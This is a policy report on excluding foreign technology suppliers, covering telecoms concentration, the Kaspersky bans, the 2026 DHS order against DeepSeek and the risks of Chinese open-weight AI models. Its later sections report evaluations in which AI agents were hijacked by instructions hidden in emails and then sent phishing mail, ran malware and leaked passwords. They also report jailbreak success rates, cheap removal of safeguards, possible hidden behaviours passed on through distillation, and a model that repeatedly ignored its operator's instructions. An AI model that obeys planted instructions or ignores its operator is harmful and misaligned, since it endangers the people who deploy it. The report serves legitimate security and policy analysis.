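The 2018 outage illustrates the risk of supplier concentration, where many operators depend on so few suppliers that one failure affects them all. Five companies (Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia, ZTE and Samsung) held 96% of the world radio equipment market in the first half of 2026, according to the research firm Dell’Oro Group (2026). Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson secure nearly two-thirds of the RAN market share* reported that the top two together had almost two-thirds of the market in 2025.

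The choice is narrower where governments exclude Chinese suppliers. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* gives the 2025 rankings by the research firm Omdia:

| Region | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
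| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

In North America, Ericsson had more than 60% of the radio market in the first half of 2025, according to *Dell'Oro Group* on the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog. Exclusion can explain only a little of that share, because Huawei had sold mainly to small American carriers, but it does keep Huawei and ZTE from competing for the rest of the market. In Europe, where Huawei still ranks third, the EU's draft law would remove a supplier that many large operators use.

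Exclusion has not reduced Huawei's share of the worldwide radio access network market. That share was 31.3% in 2023 and rose in 2024, thanks to China and emerging markets, according to TelecomLead's *Huawei maintains top spot in RAN market amid stabilization*. Huawei gained again in 2025, and market concentration reached a ten-year high, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Dell’Oro* (2026). A weak market also discourages newcomers. The radio equipment market shrank by about a fifth between 2022 and 2024, and Dell'Oro expects it to grow only 1% a year until 2030. Open radio equipment, which the UK funded to bring in new suppliers, has not changed this. Mavenir, the software company behind part of Copper Valley's new network in Alaska, has scaled back. Dell'Oro's analyst Stefan Pongratz thinks radio networks that mix several suppliers are unlikely to play a major role even at the start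 of 6G, according to Fierce Network's *Dell'Oro*.

The 2018 failure was in the core network, which has its own equipment market. Ericsson, Huawei and ZTE together took 70.9% of revenue in that market in 2025, according to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Omdia’s 2025 Mobile Core Network Leaders*. An operator that cannot buy from Chinese companies can choose only Ericsson from those three. The next largest vendors are Nokia, NEC and Samsung.

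If every supplier has the same small chance, p, of a total failure in a given year, concentration does not change the average share of a country's customers who lose service each year. When supplier *i* serves a share *sᵢ* of customers, that average is the sum of p × *sᵢ*. The shares add up to one, so the sum is p whether the country has two suppliers or ten.

With fewer suppliers, more people lose service at once when one fails. Analysts usually measure concentration by adding up the squares of the suppliers' shares, so three equal suppliers score 0.33 and two score 0.50. Multiplying that score by p, each supplier's probability of failing, gives the average squared size of an outage, which counts one large failure as worse than several small ones. By this measure, going from three equal suppliers to two makes outages 50% worse, although the average customer loses service no more often.

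Large failures should get that extra weight. When O2's network failed, a doctor could borrow a phone on another network, but that would not have helped if both networks had had the same fault. The calculation assumes that a fault hits all of a supplier's customers, which Telstra's experience shows is too pessimistic. It also assumes that all suppliers are equally reliable, which is uncertain because British inspectors never examined Huawei's competitors in the same way. If Huawei's equipment did fail more often, removing it could reduce the average number of outages while making the remaining ones larger.

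### Did the effort go into the wrong risk?

Salt Typhoon gives critics of exclusion a strong argument. Congress made up to $4.98 billion available to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from small carriers, while Chinese intelligence collected what it wanted from large carriers through American products. A carrier could have replaced all its Huawei radios and still been vulnerable through a 2018 flaw in Cisco equipment. The NCSC's 2020 warning against replacing Huawei too quickly rested on the same conflict between excluding a vendor and keeping networks secure.

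The criticism is weaker as an account of American spending. AT&T and Verizon were too large to apply to the fund, so they did not divert money or engineers from patching routers to take part in it. The criticism is stronger when applied to the government's priorities, since the FCC expanded the Covered List in the months after it dropped the security duty. The conflict is more direct in the UK, and would be in the EU, because operators there pay for removal themselves and may need the same engineers for removal and patching.

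Defenders of exclusion reply that breaking in through a flaw and controlling a network as its supplier are different threats, and a network can face both. An intruder has to find a weakness and usually leaves traces, such as an unexpected account or an open port. Once staff find these, they can shut the intruder out, as T-Mobile's did. A supplier doesn't need a flaw, because operators install its updates deliberately, and they can't cut it off without also losing its repairs. Prompt patching would have stopped many of Salt Typhoon's break-ins, but it would also deliver a hostile supplier's changes sooner, so good maintenance and exclusion can't replace each other.

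The intrusions can also support either side's view of Beijing. They show that the Chinese state will work for years to get data from foreign carriers, which makes it more plausible that it would use Huawei if it could. They also show that it can get this data without Huawei, and as long as that stays easy, removing Huawei does less to prevent spying than supporters of removal hope. Salt Typhoon provides less evidence about sabotage or a cut-off of supplies, because the hackers were collecting information and had reason to keep the networks running.

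On balance, the critics are right that the US left a proven route for intrusion open while it worked to close a suspected one. That is a good reason to restore security duties for carriers, but it does not show that Huawei equipment was safe to keep.

### Evidence that could settle it

Forensic records can show whether a particular attack was a break-in by outsiders or the work of the supplier. A break-in like Salt Typhoon's leaves evidence of an exploited flaw, a new account and connections from outside addresses. An attack by the supplier might instead arrive as a validly signed update from its own server. To detect it, investigators would need to compare the update with the code the supplier had shown to inspectors or sent to other customers, and British inspectors found even the first comparison very hard.

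Knowing how the hackers first got in would also help. If investigators traced some entries to a supplier's maintenance connection, or to equipment that Chinese carriers kept in American data centres, the case for exclusion would be much stronger. If they traced every entry to an old flaw or a stolen password, the case for spending first on patching and monitoring would be stronger.

Spain kept Huawei in its mobile networks and Denmark's operators replaced their Chinese equipment, so researchers could also compare how often hackers entered carriers in each country and how long they stayed. They would have to allow for how hard each country looked for intrusions. The five countries that the agencies named all restrict Huawei to some degree, but they also share intelligence closely and are obvious targets for Chinese spies, so the list is weak evidence on whether exclusion works.

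Even a good comparison would miss a supplier whose government was saving its access for a crisis. Intelligence about orders to the supplier could reveal such a plan, and so could finding hidden functions in its equipment. However, American carriers are destroying the devices that laboratories could search for those functions.

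## Kaspersky and DeepSeek: US orders to remove software

On 13 September 2017, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered civilian agencies to remove products from Kaspersky Lab, a Moscow company best known for antivirus software. This was years before the US government paid any carrier to take down Huawei radios. In 2026 DHS issued a similar order against the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek. Software can usually be removed much faster than radio equipment, but finding every copy is harder than removing it, especially when the software is an AI model.

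### Kaspersky in federal agencies

Antivirus software gives its maker unusual power over a computer. It reads almost every file, runs with nearly full control of the machine, receives updates several times a day and can send suspicious files to the maker for analysis. DHS argued that the Russian government could exploit that access with or without Kaspersky's cooperation.

A few weeks after the directive, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that hackers working for Russia had taken secret files from an NSA contractor's home computer in 2015, after Kaspersky's software identified the files. Kaspersky said its software had flagged some files as malware and uploaded them, as it would for any customer, and that its chief executive then had them deleted. It denied giving them to anyone. In both accounts, ordinary antivirus software copied secret American files to a Russian company, which is roughly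 what DHS feared.

The directive gave agencies 30 days to find out whether they had Kaspersky products, 60 days to plan their removal and 90 days to begin it. That November, a DHS official told Congress that about 15% of agencies had found some. The share was small because Kaspersky sold mainly to households and businesses. Agencies could replace the software with any of several competing products, without needing tower crews, permits or barges.

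But Kaspersky also licensed its virus-scanning engine to other companies, which built it into their own security software and network devices. The directive covered only Kaspersky-branded products and explicitly excluded code embedded in other companies' products, so an agency could comply fully and still be running Kaspersky's engine inside, for example, an American-branded firewall.

Congress closed that gap in December 2017 by banning, from 1 October 2018, all federal use of products that Kaspersky had developed or provided in whole or in part. The ban also applied to contractors. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* describes the rule that added it to contracts signed after 16 July, including those for very small purchases and ordinary off-the-shelf products, which procurement rules often exempt.

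Agencies then had to find embedded copies that might not be named on the label or the invoice. They had some ways to do this. Companies needed a licence to use the engine, so Kaspersky and its licensees knew which products contained it. Network administrators could also look for the engine's recognisable files and regular updates.

### The 2024 sales ban

Private customers could keep buying Kaspersky products until 2024, when the Commerce Department banned the company from selling its software in the United States. The ban, issued on 20 June, ended new sales on 20 July and updates to existing customers on 29 September. It did not require anyone to uninstall the software, but antivirus software without updates soon stops recognising new threats, so ending the updates amounted to a removal order.

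Kaspersky closed its US business and arranged for another company, Pango, to take over its consumer customers. In September 2024 many Windows users found that UltraAV, a product few of them had heard of, had replaced Kaspersky on their computers. Kaspersky had emailed customers about the change, but some said they had not known it would happen automatically.

The switch spared many people a period without protection. It also showed the power that had worried DHS in 2017, because Kaspersky used its own update channel to install another company's software on its customers' computers.

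On 19 July 2024, the day before new Kaspersky sales had to stop, a faulty update from CrowdStrike, a trusted American security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, including machines at airlines and hospitals. The failure resembled Ericsson's at O2. Like Kaspersky's software, CrowdStrike's runs with deep access to the computer and updates itself often.

### How long removal takes

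| Exclusion | Start | Deadline | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky in federal agencies | September 2017 | 1 October 2018 | About a year |
| Kaspersky sales to private US customers | 20 June 2024 | 29 September 2024, when updates ended | 101 days |
| DeepSeek in civilian agencies | 24 July 2026 | Immediate, unless an agency seeks an exception | None |
| Huawei and ZTE in small US carriers | July 2022 | 8 May 2026 for most, with extensions as late as March 2027 | Nearly four years or more |
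| Huawei in UK 5G networks | July 2020 | End of 2027 | Almost seven and a half years |

These are deadlines, and agencies or companies may have finished earlier or later, but the gap in removal times between software and telecoms equipment is still large. A program can be replaced over a network, whereas a carrier has to send a crew to every mast. An antivirus program also works largely by itself, so replacing it rarely disturbs anything else, while a new base station has to work with the rest of the carrier's network.

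An AI model can resemble either case. If a few employees use a chatbot, an agency can switch it off in an afternoon. A model built into a health agency's claims system is more like a base station. The agency has tested prompts for it and trained staff to work around its mistakes. A replacement will behave differently, so the agency will have to test the whole system again.

The federal Kaspersky ban also left organizations outside the government exposed. For almost seven years between the directive and the sales ban, a private hospital or power company could legally install software that the government considered too dangerous for its own offices.

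### From one company to a general procedure

The government had to deal with Kaspersky piecemeal. DHS could tell civilian agencies how to secure their systems, but its directive did not cover the military or the intelligence agencies, so Congress had to pass a law that named the company. Kaspersky sued, arguing among other things that Congress had unconstitutionally punished it without a trial. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in November 2018, finding the ban a reasonable precaution. Still, it would be impractical for Congress to pass a new law for every risky supplier.

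A month later it enacted the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* traces directly to the Kaspersky directive. The council that recommends orders under the Act has members from seven parts of the government, including DHS, the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. An order goes through these steps:

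1. **Referral.** An agency reports a possible risk, or the council takes up a supplier on its own initiative.
2. **Assessment.** The council considers the supplier and its products. If it recommends an order, it has to explain which less intrusive measures it considered and why they would not be enough.
3. **Notice.** The council tells the supplier, and shares the information behind the recommendation as far as national security allows. The supplier has 30 days to respond.
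4. **Decision.** The council cannot issue an order itself. The Director of National Intelligence decides for intelligence systems, the Secretary of Homeland Security for civilian agencies and the Secretary of Defense for defence systems.
5. **Appeal.** The supplier can challenge an order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days.

This gives a supplier more protection than Kaspersky had from Congress, though the supplier may have to answer evidence that it cannot see.

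The procedure produced its first order only in 2025, almost seven years after the Act, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. Because the decision is split three ways, a supplier can be barred from one part of the government and acceptable in another. The Acronis order covered intelligence systems, so it did not by itself stop a civilian agency from buying the same backup software.

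### The order against DeepSeek

DeepSeek became famous in January 2025, when it released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower price. Inside Government Contracts' *U.S. Federal and States Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) reports that the US Navy told its members on 24 January, days after the release, not to use DeepSeek's models for work or privately, and that NASA banned them from its devices and data a week later. Several states passed similar rules for their employees. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026).

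A general order for civilian agencies came a year and a half later. The order is dated 24 July 2026, but DHS filed the notice on 19 October and the Federal Register, the government's official journal, published it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). The notice's appendix contains the order, number 2026-01, and Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes its main provisions.

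Agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates "effective immediately after issuance of this Order". The ban also covers their lists of approved products and online marketplaces. They must immediately remove any products they already have, or seek an exception. The order does not cover national security systems or systems for the most sensitive intelligence. Bot Mutiny, citing TechCrunch, adds that Congress had already restricted DeepSeek in intelligence agencies' national security systems in December 2025.

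An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order". It can cite, for example, harm to a critical part of its work. CISA, part of DHS, approves or rejects each request.

It is unclear when those 60 days ended. The deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication, if the period began on the date on the order, and 19 December if it began on publication. The earlier date is the more natural reading for an agency that received the order in July, but it leaves no time for an agency that discovered in October that a contractor's product contained DeepSeek.

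Although the order says "immediately", it also provides for a period when removal is incomplete. During that period, DHS encourages but does not require agencies to monitor traffic entering and leaving their networks, control the movement of data out of them and flag unusual activity. These steps would work well against an employee using DeepSeek's website, which sends data to a known address. They would not detect a DeepSeek model running on an agency's own server, because it does not need to connect to any outside system.

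No public count shows how many agencies were using DeepSeek in July 2026 or have since removed it. Official use was probably small, since agencies such as NASA had banned it in early 2025. Unofficial use is harder to rule out. In January 2025, Bloomberg reported that Pentagon employees had used DeepSeek's chatbot on work computers for at least two days before the department blocked it.

### Most of the risks concern the hosted service

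*DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026) quotes a DHS notice saying that DeepSeek's models "present multiple threat vectors". According to the order, DeepSeek's servers are in China, where the law gives the government wide power to access private companies' systems. The order also says that DeepSeek collects personal information when people register and may track them, and that employees' prompts could reveal sensitive information. DHS cited critical vulnerabilities that outside researchers found in the company's iPhone app and warned, "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities."

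Only the last of these clearly applies to someone who downloads the weights and runs them privately:

| Risk that DHS cited | DeepSeek's own service or app | Weights on an agency's server | Another model trained on DeepSeek's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese state access to servers | Yes | No | No |
| Collection of users' personal data | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts sent to China | Yes | No, unless surrounding software sends them | No |
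| Vulnerabilities in the iPhone app | Yes | No | No |
| Malware or flaws in the model | Yes | Possible | No malware files, but some habits may carry over |

Malware and hidden behaviour are different problems. Some older model file formats can carry a program that runs when someone opens the file. DeepSeek publishes its weights in a newer format that holds only numbers, so the weights cannot do this. However, people often download extra code to run a model, and that code needs checking. Hidden behaviour would be part of the numbers. For example, a model might write subtly insecure software when a prompt mentions a certain organisation. Scanning the file cannot detect this, so laboratories have to test for it by running the model.

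DHS had a strong case against DeepSeek's hosted service, because the servers are in China and the company's privacy policy, which the order cites, describes the data it collects. The order treats the downloaded weights the same way, although the case against them is much weaker because it rests on what they "may contain". That possibility could still justify caution in a tax or benefits system.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

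The order covers DeepSeek's own products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The second part looks like a lesson from Kaspersky, whose engine was hidden inside other companies' products. Without it, a contractor could sell an agency a DeepSeek model under the contractor's own name.

The wording is broad, however, and it can mean at least three things:

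- **A product that contains DeepSeek.** A document-search tool sends questions to a DeepSeek model or runs one on its own server.
- **A product built on a modified DeepSeek model.** A company downloads the weights, trains them further on legal documents and sells the result under another name.
- **A product that somebody made with DeepSeek's help.** A company trains a different model on DeepSeek's answers, or a programmer uses DeepSeek to write part of an ordinary accounting program that contains no AI at all.

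Press reports differ on which products the order covers. The Korea Times described it as covering third-party products "using" DeepSeek implementations, which would include the document-search tool but not the accounting program. Chan wrote that it covers products "developed using DeepSeek", which could include both. The order's wording is closer to Chan's. Taken literally, it would bar the accounting program, but DHS cannot have wanted that, because the finished program has no connection with DeepSeek.

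The difficult case is a model distilled from DeepSeek. Suppose a contractor offers a civilian agency a tool that sorts letters from the public. The tool could have this history:

1. A university downloads R1, runs it on its own computers and asks it 100,000 questions. DeepSeek's licence allows this.
2. The university publishes R1's answers as a free dataset.
3. An American company trains a model on many sources. The R1 dataset makes up a few per cent of them.
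4. The contractor licenses that model, trains it further on sample letters and builds the tool.
5. The agency buys the tool and runs it on an American cloud service.

The tool contains none of DeepSeek's weights and never contacts its servers, so it has none of the risks that make the hosted service dangerous. But because R1 contributed to its development, a literal reader could say that the order bans the tool. The contractor may not know that R1 was used, since the American company may not have published a list of its training data.

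DeepSeek's own releases make it harder to say what counts as a DeepSeek product. Along with R1, it released six smaller models, made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, both freely downloadable, on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. All six are DeepSeek products by any definition. But the ones based on Llama began with an American company's weights, and anyone could use R1 to make a very similar model without DeepSeek's involvement.

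### Does anything dangerous pass on?

The answer should determine how broadly DHS reads its clause. A student model learns from text its teacher writes, so it can pick up the teacher's visible habits. If the training data includes answers in which DeepSeek avoids a subject the Chinese government considers sensitive, or slants what it says, the student may do the same.

Less visible traits can also pass from one model to another. In 2025 Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers unrelated to that preference. They trained a second copy of the original model on the lists, and it also came to favour owls. Filtering the data for suspicious content would not have prevented this. The effect largely disappeared when the two models started from different base models.

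This gives DHS a good reason to include the modified DeepSeek model, which starts from DeepSeek's weights, but much less reason to include a Llama model trained on R1's answers, like the one in the letter-sorting tool. The experiment used harmless preferences and deliberately chosen training data, so it does not show that a supplier could reliably plant a dangerous behaviour that survives training by other companies on other material. An agency would also test the letter-sorting tool on real letters before relying on it, and testing is the better defence against odd behaviour from any source.

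### Looking for DeepSeek inside another model

If DHS wanted to ban everything derived from DeepSeek, agencies would have to check where each AI product came from. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, calls third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge". The difficulty depends on how the developer used DeepSeek.

An unmodified copy is the easiest to find because an investigator can compare the file's digital fingerprint with that of the published weights. But many users compress a model to run it on cheaper machines, which changes the fingerprint. The investigator then has to compare the weights themselves, which would still closely match the original.

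That comparison also works for most models that someone has trained further, because additional training usually changes each weight only slightly. But it requires access to the weights. If a contractor offers its tool only as an online service, the agency can see only the answers and would have to rely on the contractor or send in an auditor.

Comparing weights does not reveal distillation, because the student may differ in size from the teacher and share none of its weights. The only direct evidence is in the training data or the model's behaviour, and behaviour is unreliable evidence. After DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, users noticed that it sometimes said it was ChatGPT. That could mean that DeepSeek trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or only that its training data included some of the many web pages where people had posted them.

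Even a fairly good behavioural test would wrongly flag many suppliers. Suppose agencies use 100 AI products, and 5 of them contain a model distilled from DeepSeek. A test that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 10% of the others would, on average, flag 4.5 products correctly and 9.5 wrongly. Only about a third of the flags would be right, and an agency could not fairly cancel a contract on that basis.

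In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" from American models, Bot Mutiny reported. American AI companies can detect distillation of their own models more easily than DeepSeek can, because requests to most leading American models pass through the developer's servers and the developer can check its records for suspicious patterns. DeepSeek's weights are free to download, so neither DeepSeek nor anyone else could see the university in the example questioning its own copy of R1.

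Products that use DeepSeek's models are harder to trace than those that used Kaspersky's engine. A company that wanted the engine had to sign a contract, so somebody had a list of the products that contained it. DeepSeek's licence requires no registration, and nobody has such a list. The FCC's rule on components from companies on its Covered List is also easier to enforce than a ban on DeepSeek's models would be, because an inspector can open a device and find the chip, whereas a distilled model contains no such part.

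An enforceable rule would be narrower than the order's wording. It could ban the hosted service and every product that contains DeepSeek's weights, modified or not. For distilled models, it could require suppliers to disclose what they know and let the agency decide whether more testing is necessary. A company could still disguise its product's origin by distilling DeepSeek into a new model instead of modifying it, but that takes extra work, and the new model would lack most of the features that made DeepSeek a concern.

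### What contractors have to do

The order binds agencies, but contractors have to do much of the work of complying. Procurement rules that took effect in December 2023 bar contractors from supplying products covered by an applicable order under the Act, or using them to carry out the contract. A consultancy that used DeepSeek to draft a report for a civilian agency could therefore break the rules even if it delivered only the report.

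The contract clause originally required companies to check the government's contracting website for new orders at least once every three months. If they found a banned product, they had to report it within three business days and follow up within ten business days to explain what they had done about it. They also had to put the same requirements into their subcontracts. The government has since shortened its procurement rules. OPM, the federal personnel agency, says the requirements for carrying out these orders have been "streamlined" and moved to a new part of the regulations.

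The 2023 clause asked bidders to make a "reasonable inquiry" before promising that their products complied. They had to check information they already had, but the clause specifically did not require an audit. The contractor with the letter-sorting tool would have asked its own staff, found no mention of DeepSeek and truthfully said that it knew of none. The standard is sensible, since few small companies could investigate the training data of a model that they license. But it means that the government's main check on derived models covers only information the contractor already has. If a company knowingly lies, however, the government can sue it for up to three times the government's losses.

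Automatic controls help with products that carry a known name. The General Services Administration (GSA) runs an online shop for federal agencies and hides products from Kaspersky and other suppliers under similar orders. It can hide a listing with "DeepSeek" in it, but not one for a letter-sorting tool if the seller does not know the tool's full history.

Contracts could fill some of the gap. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that in October 2026 GSA issued rules for buying AI that agencies can use immediately in new contracts, before the formal rulemaking. Terms like these would be the natural place to require a seller to name every underlying model in its product, including those from other companies. That requirement would expose the modified DeepSeek model and be a small burden for honest sellers. It would not uncover an R1 dataset in step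 three of the letter-sorting tool's history unless the American company also disclosed its training data.

### One company among many

The order does not affect private companies or individuals. A hospital run by the Department of Veterans Affairs, which is a civilian agency, must remove DeepSeek, while a private hospital can run the same model on its patients' records, subject to ordinary privacy law. Similarly, between 2017 and 2024, private companies could use Kaspersky software that federal agencies had to remove.

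The order also names only one supplier. An agency that removes a DeepSeek model can replace it with one from Alibaba or Moonshot, two other Chinese developers, without violating the order. Chinese law gives the government the same power over them as over DeepSeek. If the risk comes from a supplier's home country, as most of DHS's reasons suggest, an order against one company addresses only a small part of it.

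Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, wants to go further with his No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all AI models from countries that the US considers foreign adversaries from federal systems, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The ban would close the Alibaba loophole, and DHS would not have to investigate each new developer. It would also make tracing harder, because contractors would have to look for descendants of dozens of Chinese model families, some of which are among the most popular starting points for other companies' products. Removing a model because of its origin would sometimes mean accepting a weaker or more expensive one, and the size of that loss would depend on the available substitutes. American suppliers can be excluded too, as when the Pentagon ordered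 the removal of Anthropic's model Claude.

Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning responded to the DeepSeek order on the day of publication, accusing Washington of stretching national security too far and politicizing technology and trade. She promised to protect Chinese companies' rights but announced no retaliation. The headline of Chan's article attributes the reply to DeepSeek, but the company had not commented.

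China objected in similar terms to the EU's planned phase-out of Chinese telecoms equipment. Its complaint about DeepSeek is weakest for the hosted service, because DeepSeek's servers are in China and few governments would let their employees send official documents to a rival country. The complaint is stronger for distilled models, because DHS has not explained why a tool with no link to DeepSeek's servers or weights would endanger anyone.

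China also proposed restricting exports of certain advanced AI models the week before DHS published the order, Chan reported. If it applies the restrictions to open-weight models, companies outside China that have built products on them could lose access to newer versions. They could keep running the weights they have already downloaded, and neither government could easily find all the copies.

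## Chinese open-weight models: measured risks and available substitutes

The DHS order covers both the chatbot on DeepSeek's servers and the weights that anyone can download. Other Chinese companies also offer their models both ways. With some exceptions, China's leading developers publish the details of their models and sell access for much less than American companies charge, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026). Anyone deciding whether to allow these models needs to know how the risk depends on how people use them.

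### Risks by way of use

Suppose a hospital wants to use Kimi, a family of models from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It could send its questions to Moonshot's service, download the weights and run them on its own machines or rented servers, or buy a product that another company made by training Kimi further.

| Risk | Developer's hosted service | Weights on the user's machines | Product built on a derived model |
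|---|---|---|---|
| Data sent abroad | Yes, with every prompt | No, unless surrounding software sends it | Depends on where the seller runs the product |
| Hostile updates | At any time, without notice | Only if the user installs a new version | Only through the seller |
| Sudden withdrawal | Access can end at once | The copy keeps working, but new versions may stop | The product keeps working, but the seller may get no new versions |
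| Hidden behaviour | Possible, and the developer can change it | Possible, but fixed | Possible, though further training may weaken it |
| Ordinary weakness to attack | The developer may add filters | The user has to add filters | The seller has to add filters |

The hosted service is the worst choice in almost every row. The House China committee found that DeepSeek's service sends Americans' data to China through infrastructure connected to a firm that the U.S. government has designated a Chinese military company, according to HSToday's *U.S. House Select Committee Report*. The developer of a hosted service could also give testers one model and a particular customer another.

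Constant updates made telecoms equipment very hard to inspect, but downloaded model weights stay the same until their owner replaces them. A test result therefore remains valid for as long as a hospital keeps the same weights and surrounding software.

Overseas users could lose access to Chinese models. In July 2026 Chinese officials discussed limits on overseas access to the country's best models with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). Export controls that China proposed in October would cover the overseas deployment of models containing restricted technology, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). But they exempt access through an API, the connection that programs use to reach a hosted model, so they could restrict overseas deployment,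 which is safer, while still allowing the riskier API access.

Washington could also interrupt the supply of these models. In July, Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* said the Trump administration was certain to put some Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that cut Huawei off from American chips. But Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, was on that list when it released a stronger model in August, so a listing doesn't necessarily stop new versions.

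Licence terms can also change. Some newer Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which investigated these models with the House China committee.

### How widely critical sectors use them

There seems to be no public count of the hospitals, banks or grid operators in the US or Europe that use Chinese models. The best evidence covers the economy as a whole. House committees put Chinese models' share of downloads on the leading open-model site at 41% over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Downloads are a poor measure of use, because automated systems may download the same file thousands of times, while a bank can serve all its staff from one copy.

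The committees' three case studies show what adoption looks like. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on infrastructure in the US. The models handle about 80,000 conversations with guests and hosts a day and summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had made non-trivial use of 25 Chinese model families, which it defined as at least $5,000 of computing and serving costs. It could move most uses to another model almost immediately, but replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so sales records would not have revealed this use.

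The third company, Anysphere, makes the programming tool Cursor. It built Cursor's main model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model, but this became public only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model. An electricity company whose programmers use Cursor could therefore be using a model derived from a Chinese one without having chosen to.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expects utilities to choose models on price and ignore security. His prediction is plausible, but it isn't evidence that utilities use Chinese models now. The clearest evidence of use in a critical sector comes from China, where hundreds of hospitals installed DeepSeek's models in early 2025, according to an article that year in *JAMA*.

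### Hijacking

Much of the public testing comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. Its most relevant tests for a hospital cover agent hijacking. An agent is a model that uses tools such as email to carry out tasks. In a hijacking attempt, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent will read, such as an email or a calendar entry, to try to make the agent follow them.

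In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that agents running on R1-0528, the most secure DeepSeek model, were on average 12 times as likely to follow hidden instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* adds that R1 tried to send out two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for American models.

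Later Chinese models did better. In July 2026 CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in a simulated workspace with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. For each combination of model, task and place to hide an attack, the testers chose from 31 publicly known attacks the one that worked best on a separate set of examples, then measured how often it succeeded. None of the selected attacks hijacked GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

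CAISI then used an automated system that kept generating new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones. Testing with known attacks alone would therefore have made it look safer than it was, so CAISI recommends tests that adapt to the model.

These comparisons favour the American models in one respect. CAISI tested them as their developers sell them, with extra filters that block some dangerous prompts and answers, but ran the Chinese weights on its own servers without such filters, as a careless user would. A hospital could add its own filters and probably narrow the gap. CAISI did not test the Chinese companies' hosted services, so the results are weak evidence about those services.

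CAISI may be biased, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". But it has also published results that favour Chinese models, including GLM-5.2's resistance to known attacks, which makes its criticisms more credible. Its tests show that some Chinese models are much easier to hijack than others, so country of origin is a weak guide to this risk.

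### Help for attackers

CAISI also measures how easily people can get a model to help with crime. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. GLM-5.2 refused most such requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which testers asked it to build working attacks on software without stating a malicious purpose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and American institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting such work either.

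Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, was more dangerous. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while the same attacks failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but CAISI rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Its safeguards are also cheap to remove. The House committees cite an assessment in which about $4,400 of work cut its refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

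This evidence supports arguments against publishing such weights, but it gives little reason to bar a hospital from using them, because an attacker can download GLM-5.3 no matter which model the hospital uses. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model, according to public reports cited by the House Homeland Security Committee. Banning DeepSeek inside those banks would not have prevented the break-ins.

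In tests by the security firm Irregular, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). An agent that ignores instructions is a danger to its own operator, particularly on a network that also runs medical devices.

### Performance and price

The next table gives scores from two CAISI evaluations in 2026, as percentages. PortBench measures how well a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. CAISI keeps its questions private, so developers cannot train on them.

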